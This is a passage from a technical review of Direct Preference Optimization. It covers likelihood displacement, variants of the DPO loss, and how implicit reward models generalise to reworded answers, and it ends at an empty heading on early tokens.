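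A fall of this kind need not harm the model's mathematics. The probability of the step that decided the label moved in the right direction, and other wordings of the same correct working may gain the probability that the shared tokens lose. But training also lowers the probability of valid reasoning simply because it appeared in a rejected solution. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in models that answer questions about images, where the preferred and rejected answers often name the same objects correctly. They argue that lowering the probability of those shared names makes a model rely less on the image and more on what usually appears in text, which leads it to invent details.

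Arka Pal and colleagues had reported in 2024 that preferred answers lose probability when few edits separate the two answers. That fits the analysis, but the number of edits did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback. Both results can hold because displacement depends on how many shared tokens follow a difference and how the network represents them. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found an UltraFeedback pair in which both answers consist of the word "Female". If the tokens are the same, the margin is always zero and training on the pair changes nothing. They also measured $g_w \cdot g_l$ on the UltraFeedback test set and found it positive for 71.4% of pairs, so some entanglement is normal in ordinary data.

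### Spillover between pairs

An answer's probability also changes when the model trains on other pairs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) start from an idealised case in which each answer's score moves independently. In that case, one training step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model currently predicts. The model initially predicts 50% for every comparison, so a preferred answer that has won its only comparison should become more probable.

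After one training step on a single pair, a language model gave the preferred answer more probability and the rejected answer less, while unrelated answers hardly changed. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained noticeably, although it was not in the data. When Kim and colleagues took one step on many pairs together, many of the preferred answers lost probability. They attribute this partly to the same spillover, in which pushing down one rejected answer also pushes down similar answers, including some that are preferred in other pairs.

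The comparison shows that pairs interfere with each other, but not how much of the interference comes from similar meaning. Razin and colleagues' theory suggests that similar meaning is not the only source, since extra pairs can lower a preferred answer's probability even when they are quite different from it. A training step that raises the preferred answer's probability on a single pair also doesn't guarantee that the probability will keep rising. When Jian and colleagues tracked a small Qwen model through DPO training, the preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, and the gradient term $\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ turned from positive to negative.

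### Changing the loss

Filtering removes the pairs that cause the most displacement, but it also discards whatever the model could learn from them. Most fixes keep the data and change the loss. In the table, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, and $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the ratios of policy probability to reference probability. The loss is $-\log \sigma$ of the quantity shown, plus any extra term.

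| Method | Quantity inside σ | Extra term in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $s_w - s_l$ | none |
| DPO-Positive | $s_w - s_l - \lambda \max(0, -\log t_w)$ | none |
| Added likelihood term | $s_w - s_l$ | $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ |
| DPO-Shift | $s_w - f s_l$, with $f$ below 1 | none |
| SquaredPO | $s_w/t_w - s_l/t_l$ | none |
| Normalised rewards | $s_w - s_l$ | a penalty for changing the pair's total length-normalised probability |

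DPO-Positive, by Pal and colleagues, leaves DPO alone while the preferred answer is at or above its reference probability and adds a penalty when it falls below. Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues instead added a term that always rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. Gradient entanglement gives a way of comparing such changes. Let $k$ be the strength of the push on the preferred answer divided by the strength of the push on the rejected one. The preferred answer gains if

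$$g_w \cdot g_l \le k \lVert g_w \rVert^2,$$

and the rejected answer loses if $g_w \cdot g_l \le \lVert g_l \rVert^2 / k$. DPO has $k = 1$. An added likelihood term raises $k$, and does so increasingly as training succeeds, because the factor $\sigma(-M)$ weakens the rest of the gradient. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, $k$ is 2 at the start and about 11.5 at a margin of 3. The cost is in the second condition, which becomes harder to satisfy, so too strong a term could let rejected answers gain.

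In Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, preferred answers consistently gained probability under DPO-Positive and three other losses that directly reward their likelihood. The added terms therefore affect probability as intended, but this result doesn't show that the summaries improved. The refusal experiment is a better test of usefulness, and there the added term prevented the harm but gained less than filtering did. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues also propose dividing each answer's gradient by its norm. Then $k = \lVert g_l \rVert / \lVert g_w \rVert$, and both conditions reduce to $g_w \cdot g_l \le \lVert g_w \rVert \lVert g_l \rVert$, which is always true.

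DPO-Shift raises $k$ to $1/f$ by multiplying the rejected answer's reward by a factor $f$ below 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this makes the preferred answer more probable than DPO does whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive on average, and that it usually narrows the margin. Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback showed both effects. With $f = 0.95$, its perplexity on held-out preferred answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so a typical token had a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.05. Smaller values of $f$ raised the probability of preferred answers further but made the model worse at telling preferred from rejected answers. Setting $f$ to 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

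The gains in judged quality are less convincing. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama 3 8B and 6.88 with Qwen 2 7B. The best of 16 DPO-Shift settings scored 6.74 and 7.04. But only seven of the settings beat DPO with Llama and only three with Qwen, so picking the best one afterwards exaggerates the benefit. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge's prompt included the dataset's reference answer and instructions to reward closeness to it, which favours a method designed to keep such answers probable.

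ACPO, the method for image models, adjusts the same multiplier during training. It applies DPO's full push until the margin reaches a target that grows with the answers' combined length, then reduces the push on the rejected answer, to zero if necessary. In Huang and colleagues' tests on InternVL3 models, this stopped the decline in preferred answers' rewards and usually improved scores on hallucination and general benchmarks. Their training data are private, so the result is hard to reproduce.

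SquaredPO changes the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with a more general measure. Each answer contributes its reference probability multiplied by $f(t)$, where $t$ is the answer's policy probability divided by its reference probability. For KL, $f(t) = t \log t$. (This $f$ is unrelated to DPO-Shift's multiplier.) They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset.

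This matters because $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37, not at 1. If some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as the answers in the data, which is likely when there are only two answers per prompt, every optimal policy for the flawed objective cuts the labelled answers to 37% of their reference probability or less. SquaredPO uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In effect, it divides each answer's $\beta$ by $t$, the ratio of the answer's probability to its reference probability. When a preferred answer falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its $\beta$ becomes ten times as large and pulls it back more strongly.

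Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. They also tested χPO, an earlier method that adds a second penalty alongside the KL penalty. The table gives win rates as percentages.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

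SquaredPO did not deteriorate with longer training as DPO did, but its summaries were never much better than the starting model's. After one pass, DPO matched or slightly beat it on summarisation and on two general benchmarks, even though DPO displaced more probability. The settings were standard for DPO, so tuning might help SquaredPO. Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less of it. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers whose probability fell in the first pass kept losing probability in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO's condition on $f$ is necessary for preventing displacement, but nobody has proved it sufficient. The win rates do not establish that displacement caused DPO's decline, because SquaredPO also restrains other changes to the model.

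Another approach keeps the similar pairs but doesn't compute a gradient from them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, make small random changes to the model's output layer and check whether each one raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. They combine these yes-or-no results into a direction for the update, and use ordinary DPO-style training for pairs that are easier to tell apart. The method improved length-adjusted win rates on models from five families, and probability changes within individual pairs were consistent with less displacement.

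*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* describes a penalty that keeps the total length-normalised probability of the two answers in a pair from drifting. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% and general benchmark results by more than 9%, both in relative terms. In the same study, a small set of outlier tokens accounted for a significant part of the changes in the answers' probability, which would explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred answers as a whole less probable.

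## Does DPO's score recognise the same meaning in different words?

A language model assigns probability to exact strings of tokens, so different wordings of the same answer compete for a fixed total. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives high probability to "USA", "United States" and similar answers. If the options are "USA" and "Canada", it gives "USA" the higher probability. But if "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" becomes more probable, because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A."

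The table uses made-up numbers for the same question.

| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.41 |
| USA | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| U.S. of A. | 0.001 | 0.0005 | −0.69 |
| Canada | 0.05 | 0.025 | −0.69 |
| All other answers | 0.149 | 0.0745 | −0.69 |

Before training, the three correct wordings together are 16 times as probable as "Canada", but "Canada" is 50 times as probable as "U.S. of A." This matters when a program uses the probability of one particular string as a grade, but not when the model writes the answer, since any of the correct wordings will do.

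Holtzman and colleagues correct for how common a wording is by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". If "Canada" has a probability of 0.01 after the lead-in alone and "U.S. of A." has 0.00001, the ratios are 5 and 100, so the correct option, "U.S. of A.", scores higher. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another science test.

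*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted strings cannot change the model's choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two listed options. If a model gives two options 0.60 and 0.35, all other strings share the remaining 0.05, which is too little to close the gap of 0.25. Short multiple-choice answers can meet this condition, but two 200-token answers in a preference pair are far from meeting it because nearly all the probability belongs to other strings.

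### What dividing by the reference policy cancels

DPO's score is also a ratio, but it has a different denominator. Holtzman and colleagues divide by the probability that the same model gives the answer without the question, while DPO divides by the probability that a frozen reference model gives it with the same prompt. This cancels any preference the reference model already had for particular wordings. Before training, every log-ratio is zero, so "United States" and "U.S. of A." get the same score even though one is 500 times as probable as the other.

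The division does not cancel a change that training makes to only one wording. In the table, training raises the probability of "United States" from 0.50 to 0.75. The remaining answers now share 0.25 instead of 0.50, so each loses half its probability. The correct answer, counted over all its wordings, has become more probable, but "USA" has the same log-ratio as "Canada". Used as a grader, this model would give a higher score to the wording it was trained on and score another correct wording no better than a wrong answer.

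If each answer has one meaning $m$, and $\pi(m \mid x)$ is the total probability of all wordings of that meaning, the log-ratio splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(m \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, x)}.$$

The first part is the same for every wording of the meaning. The second part measures how training has changed this wording's share of the meaning's probability. For "USA", the first part is +0.12 and the second is −0.81. The score would reflect meaning alone only if the second part stayed at zero, which requires that training on one wording change the probabilities of the others in the same proportion.

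### How a training step reaches a paraphrase

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* works out how far training on one wording carries over to another, for both implicit and explicit reward models. The two start from the same language model, train on the same pairs with the same loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. Instead of the log-ratio, the explicit model uses the inner product of a learned vector $u$ and the hidden embedding $h$ that the network produces after reading the prompt and the whole answer.

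Consider one training step on a pair, and its effect on some other answer $\bar y$. To keep the formulas readable, the analysis assumes that hidden embeddings stay fixed, so that training changes only $u$ in the explicit model and the token unembeddings in the implicit one. With $\eta$ for the step size and $M$ for the model's current margin on the pair, the explicit reward of $\bar y$ changes by

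$$\eta\,\sigma(-M)\; h_{\bar y} \cdot (h_w - h_l).$$

The reward for $\bar y$ rises if its embedding aligns better with the preferred answer's embedding than with the rejected answer's. The words of $\bar y$ affect the reward only through this embedding. Since embeddings tend to encode meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred answer should also get a higher reward, even if the two share no words.

The implicit reward of $\bar y$ changes by approximately

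$$\eta\,\beta^2 \sigma(-M)\left[\sum_{k,j} c^{\,w}_{kj}\; h_{\bar y,k} \cdot h_{w,j} \;-\; \sum_{k,j} c^{\,l}_{kj}\; h_{\bar y,k} \cdot h_{l,j}\right],$$

where $h_{\bar y,k}$ is the embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of $\bar y$, and the sums run over every pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in a training answer. Embeddings matter here too, but each inner product now carries a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. Suppose the two tokens are $a$ in $\bar y$ and $b$ in the training answer, and the model's next-token probabilities at those two positions are $p$ and $q$. The coefficient is

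$$c = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_z p(z)\,q(z),$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. If the tokens are identical, the coefficient is positive. If they differ, it can be negative, and it is most likely to be negative when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place. Words that can replace each other are exactly the words that satisfy this description. The more similar the contexts, the larger the inner product that the negative coefficient multiplies, so training on one wording can lower the score of a close paraphrase.

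For example, a model might answer a question with a single token, either "yes" (probability 0.5), "certainly" (0.2), "no" (0.2) or "nope" (0.1). It then trains on a pair with "yes" as the preferred answer and "no" as the rejected one. All the answers follow the same prompt, so every inner product is the same and can be set to 1.

| Answer | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Change in score |
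|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.34 | −0.36 | +0.70 |
| no | −0.36 | +0.94 | −1.30 |
| certainly | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| nope | −0.26 | +0.04 | −0.30 |

"Certainly" loses as much probability as "nope". The softmax keeps the total probability at 1, and "yes" gains more than "no" loses, so the other tokens together lose the difference.

### Answers made of unseen tokens

The tie between "certainly" and "nope" is an instance of a theorem in the same work. The theorem assumes that the hidden embeddings are fixed, each training answer is one token, and both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly. Under these assumptions, gradient descent with small enough steps brings both models to 100% accuracy on the training pairs. But on pairs of one-token answers that never appeared in training, the implicit model scores exactly 50% throughout training, counting each tie as half correct.

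When $h$ is fixed, training changes only the logits of the labelled tokens. Two unseen tokens therefore keep the log-odds they had under the reference policy, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training lasts.

The explicit model avoids this problem because it uses one vector $u$ for all answers. Under the same assumptions, training turns $u$ towards the direction that separates the embeddings of preferred and rejected answers by the widest gap. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. That includes nearly all pairs if embeddings of agreement and disagreement lie in different regions regardless of wording.

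The theorem assumes fixed embeddings, which is a strong assumption because ordinary training changes the whole network. When embeddings change, unseen tokens can gain or lose probability, as they do in likelihood displacement. Without the assumption, the update keeps the same terms but also includes others that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Longer answers also share common words with the training data, so few consist entirely of unseen tokens. Experiments are needed to measure how much the theorem's mechanism matters in a fully trained model.

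### Agreement in new words

The first experiment used prompts from the Persona dataset that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". They trained explicit and implicit models from four small language models on 80 prompts, updating all parameters. They then tested these models on the same answers and on rewordings such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

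Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On the rewordings, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. Changing the learning rate and $\beta$ did not materially change the results. The theorem's condition for the explicit model also almost always held. Before any training, the widest-gap direction correctly ranked all the reworded pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others.

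A score of 2% is much worse than the theorem's 50%, so the implicit models had learned something that made them prefer the wrong answers. The cause may be the answers' opening words. The training answers that agree open with "A truthful reply" or "In my view", and those that disagree open with "Considering the statement" or "My judgement". Both of the rewordings that agree open with "My", so a model that had learned to lower the probability of "My" as a first word would give lower scores to the answers it should prefer. This supports the claim that implicit rewards follow tokens, but it also means that the 2% depends on a handful of hand-written sentences and could have been much higher with different openings.

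### Reworded, translated and unfamiliar answers

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports a second set of experiments, in which six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on real preference data, either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 rewrote every answer in the UltraFeedback test set with as few of the original words as possible, or translated it into French or Spanish. The researchers checked 40 rewordings by hand and found that 39 kept the meaning. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six models.

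| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, original answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
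| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Among the models trained on UltraFeedback, explicit models average 66.5% on the three reworded or translated sets, and implicit models average 60.2%. The order reverses on the three sets from new domains, where explicit models average 62.1% and implicit models average 72.0%. The study concludes that implicit models rely more on superficial features of the tokens, which lowers their scores when the wording changes but not necessarily when the subject does.

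The UltraFeedback figures support the first half of that conclusion less well than they seem to. Rewording lowered the explicit models' scores by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7, so the explicit models led by about 11 points both before and after. Translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 9 to 11 points and the implicit models' by only about 3. If sensitivity to wording were the main difference between them, the explicit models' lead should have grown. The study counts the original lead as further evidence, on the grounds that unseen test answers are new wordings of familiar kinds of content. That is plausible, but any general weakness in the implicit models would produce the same lead. GPT-4.1 may also have removed differences in style that the original labels reflected, which would lower both sets of scores.

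The RewardMATH result is much stronger evidence. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked 97% of held-out solutions correctly. On mathematics solutions from another source, the explicit models kept their accuracy, but the implicit models fell to chance. Implicit models trained on general chat scored 73.7% on the same test. Training on mathematics therefore left implicit models worse at judging unfamiliar mathematics than training on chat did, which is hard to explain unless they had learned features specific to RewardMATH's text.

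Two controls with Llama 3.1 8B narrow down the cause of the gap. An implicit model without a reference policy, which scores answers by their log-probability alone, showed the same pattern as the ordinary implicit model, so the gap does not come from dividing by the reference policy. An explicit model that averaged the embeddings at every token of the answer behaved like the ordinary explicit model, so the gap does not come from the embeddings of partial answers either, though these can be misleading.

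Explicit generative reward models, a third kind of model, show that using token probabilities does not in itself cause the problem. Such a model is given a question and an answer, then asked whether the answer is correct, and the reward is the probability of the token "Yes". That token is the same however the answer is worded, whereas DPO's score uses the probabilities of the answer's own words. Trained on UltraFeedback, explicit generative models scored 71.4% on the original answers and 66.6% on the reworded and translated ones. Trained on RewardMATH, they scored 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics, compared with 51.5% for implicit models.

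### Is writing an answer simply harder than judging it?

A different explanation for the gap is that the implicit model uses the same network to write answers and to grade them. In many tasks, writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. If an implicit model must learn to write good answers in order to recognise them, it should judge them less well than a model that only grades.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that a model's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one without the model becoming likely to generate a correct answer. If we multiply the reference policy's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale so that the total is 1, the implicit reward of every correct answer exceeds that of every incorrect answer by exactly $\delta$. But the probability of generating a correct answer rises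 by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy generates a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy does so at most about once in 45 million.

The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The preferred answer listed the points in an order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected answer did not. After training on 1,000 such pairs, Pythia 1B ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly as an implicit reward model, slightly more than the 98.0% it reached as an explicit one. When asked to write routes for the training and test networks, the implicit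 model produced no correct cycles.

This refutes the strong form of the explanation, that judging with an implicit reward requires the ability to write good answers. But the task is unusually well suited to a token-by-token score. Both answers in a pair use the same ten labels, so differences in wording can't distort the score. A wrong route also contains a step between two points that no line connects, and the model can give the token for that step a low probability, whereas an essay with a weak argument has no single token where the flaw shows.

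*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop study, argues for a weaker form of the explanation. It says DPO gives the network a harder task because the network must learn to generate good answers instead of telling good from bad. The study reports that fitting the DPO objective takes a larger model. It also attributes the difficulty to the size of the vocabulary, because many tokens are rare and learning through their probabilities is inefficient. It proposes removing the log-softmax from the score, so that the score uses a token's raw logit instead of its log-probability.

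The Hamiltonian-cycle result does not contradict this, since a network can succeed at one task even if the objective is generally harder to fit. But difficulty in fitting the data cannot explain the UltraFeedback and RewardMATH results above. In those experiments, both kinds of model reached about the same training loss and over 99% accuracy on the training pairs, and they differed only on new answers.

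Removing the softmax in the one-token example would fix only part of the problem. The logit of "yes" rises by 1, the logit of "no" falls by 1, and those of "certainly" and "nope" do not change. "Certainly" would no longer lose score when "yes" gains, but it would still tie with "nope", because the step does not change the parameters of either word.

### Comparisons with more training data

Implicit reward models had a reputation for generalising poorly before anyone offered the token-level account. The paper introducing RewardBench, a collection of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, had noted the problem, and Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured it systematically in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, each on one of three preference datasets, and tested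 each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

On familiar data, the implicit and explicit models were about level, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3 points lower on average and up to 7 points lower. The contrast was clearest for Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, where the implicit model was more accurate than the explicit one on familiar pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate on unfamiliar pairs (66.3% against 68.3%).

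These datasets differ in prompts, answers and labellers, so Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time, using Gemma 2B. In one test, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 labelled. In the other, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit model did worse in both. The first test is closer to a test of wording, but new answers from another model differ in content as well as wording.

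Lin and colleagues' results on new subjects conflict with those of the later study. With Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback, they found that the explicit model ranked 83.0% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly and the implicit model 71.7%. In the later study, the implicit models ranked RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs more accurately after training on the same dataset. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 samples and the later study used 2,000 pairs. The explicit model's vector $u$ is learned from scratch on the training pairs, whereas the implicit model's score comes from a language model's existing output layer. That could help the implicit model when data are scarce.

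The same difference may explain why the gap on familiar data was 11 points in the later study but between 0 and 3 points in Lin and colleagues' models trained on UltraFeedback. The explicit model did not always score higher in Lin and colleagues' tests. With Gemma 2B trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, the implicit model averaged 60.1% on RewardBench and the explicit model 56.3%. In both studies the two kinds of model generalise differently, but the size of the gap and which model does better depend on the training data.

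A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), varies the wording of the request instead. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, then generated requests that each suit only one of the four. One request about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. A scorer succeeds if it ranks the fitting answer above an unfitting one. The 8-billion-parameter explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family did so in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model built on the same base and 50% for guessing. Zhou and Li tested published models, so differences in training data may contribute to the gap. Even the best of their 24 scorers reached only 70.0%, which suggests that explicit models also struggle to connect an answer's style with what the user asked for.

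### Adding meaning to the loss

Two proposals add a measure of meaning to DPO training. Both use it to weight each preference pair, but still compute the score as a sum of token log-ratios.

Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, work on models that rewrite a user's prompt for an image generator. People may prefer the picture from a rewritten prompt even though it no longer shows what the user asked for, and DPO then rewards the rewriting. Sem-DPO multiplies the loss on each pair by

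$$W = e^{-\alpha\, d(x,\, y_w)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the meanings of the original prompt $x$ and the preferred rewriting $y_w$. A frozen embedding model supplies the distance, and $\alpha$ sets how severe the discount is. With $\alpha = 2$, a rewriting at a distance of 0.1 keeps 82% of its weight and one at a distance of 0.5 keeps 37%. On three sets of prompts and two language models, Mohamed and colleagues report images that match the original prompt 8–12% better than DPO's, as measured by CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in a common space. Automatic measures of human preference rose by 5–9%.

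Mohamed and colleagues do not prove their claim that Sem-DPO keeps learned prompts within a bounded distance of the original. Their proof uses the triangle inequality to show that the distance from the original prompt to the image is at most the distance from the original to the rewritten prompt, plus the image generator's own error. This holds for any rewritten prompt, including one from ordinary DPO, and does not limit how far the rewritten prompt can drift from the original. The experimental gains are better support for the method.

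Those gains would not carry over directly to chat, because a rewritten prompt should mean the same as the original, while an answer should not mean the same as the question. The weight also does not make the score recognise paraphrases. Two equally faithful rewritings get similar weights if both are in the training data, but the weight changes only the size of the effect that training on one has on the other's score.

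He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, use meaning to set $\beta$ separately for each pair. They argue that a dangerous or false answer should affect training more than a slightly clumsy one. Three language models rate the difference between the two answers in each pair for its magnitude, $m$, and for their confidence that the difference is real, $c$. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and

$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27\, m\, c.$$

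A clear factual error with $m = c = 0.9$ gets a $\beta$ of about 0.25, while a doubtful difference in style with $m = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$ gets about 0.06. The raters also name the kind of difference, such as safety, factuality or style, but the formula does not use this label.

He and colleagues describe a larger $\beta$ as stronger enforcement, which is true only early in training, when the gradient is proportional to $\beta$ and the factual pair gets more than four times the push of the stylistic one. To reach a margin of 3, the odds must shift by 12 nats at $\beta = 0.25$ but by 50 nats at $\beta = 0.06$. Once both pairs have shifted by about 10 nats, the stylistic pair gets the stronger push, and with long enough training it would move the policy further. The method therefore gives important pairs priority only while the shifts are small.

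He and colleagues trained four models on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The table compares SP2DPO with ordinary DPO at the best of three values of $\beta$, and with a control that used a random $\beta$ for each pair. The default version of SP2DPO combines all three raters and three differently worded instructions. The best version is whichever combination of raters and instructions scored highest on the test.

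| Model | Random β | DPO, tuned β | SP2DPO, default | SP2DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 32.6 | – | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

The default version of SP2DPO beat random values of $\beta$ by 0.8 to 2.2 points on the three models with results for both, so the ratings probably carry useful information. It did not beat a single well-chosen $\beta$ on any of them. The best version did so on two of four models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, but choosing the best version after seeing the test results favours SP2DPO. In practice, SP2DPO avoids a separate search for $\beta$ on each model, but it requires language models to rate the whole dataset first.

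## Which tokens carry the score, and do they carry the preference?

DPO multiplies every token's log-ratio by the same constant, β, no matter how much the token mattered to the judge. Many tokens in an answer have no obvious connection to why someone preferred it, so several groups have proposed weighting tokens differently.

However, equal coefficients do not give tokens equal influence on training, because the gradient on a token's logit shrinks as the token's probability rises. If the model gives a comma a probability of 0.98 and the word "ammonia" a probability of 0.1, the gradients are 0.02 and 0.9, so 45 such commas add up to the same gradient as "ammonia" alone. Gradients from the same word in the two answers can also largely cancel, because both act on the same network parameters.

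### Frequent tokens

A few dozen entries in a model's vocabulary, such as "the", "and" and the comma, make up a large share of almost any text. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, counted these token types in HH-RLHF, using the vocabulary of the Qwen models. Just 69 types made up 55.1% of all answer tokens and 85.9% of the tokens that the two answers in a pair share. (If "the" occurs eight times in one answer and five times in the other, the pair shares five.)

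Saini and colleagues conclude that frequent tokens dominate DPO's score and dilute the preference in it. The token count alone does not establish this, because it doesn't measure the size of the tokens' log-ratios. Frequent tokens are often easy to predict, and training may hardly change their probability. The concentration also depends on the dataset. In a set of answers to UltraFeedback prompts, about 50 types made up 36–41% of all tokens and 47–52% of shared tokens, depending on the vocabulary. With Qwen's vocabulary, these frequent types made up 49% of shared tokens, compared with about 37% for random sets of types that covered just as much text, so they were shared more than their frequency alone would produce.

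Saini and colleagues also tested whether some token types consistently appear more often in preferred or in rejected answers. They recorded which group used each type more in 4,000 pairs, then checked whether the same held in other pairs. This signal was roughly four to five times as strong for the less frequent types as for the frequent ones.

Their most direct test used human labels. They cut up held-out answers from HH-RLHF and scored the pieces with PairRM, an existing reward model that compares two answers. The table shows how often PairRM's ranking matched the original label and the average gap between its raw scores for the two answers.

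| What PairRM read | Agreement with the human label | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 67.8% | 1.90 |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% | 0.09 |
| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% | 0.97 |
| Same number of random tokens removed | 56.7% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give 50%, so frequent tokens on their own are almost useless for predicting which answer people preferred. Removing them still lowers agreement by 6.4 points, though removing random tokens lowers it more. Some of that 6.4-point fall may come from broken grammar and missing context, as Saini and colleagues acknowledge, since PairRM learned to judge complete answers. A human reader would also learn nothing from a string of "the", "of" and commas, even if those tokens mattered a great deal in their original places.

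Cutting up answers therefore shows which words are informative to someone who reads them out of context, but it cannot show that the log-ratios of frequent tokens are uninformative, because DPO computes each log-ratio given all the earlier text. For example, "can" is one of the frequent types, but in "You can take these two medicines together" it determines whether the advice is safe or dangerous. One of the lists of frequent types for Qwen2.5 also includes the digits 0 to 5, any of which could determine whether a calculation is right.

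### Early tokens

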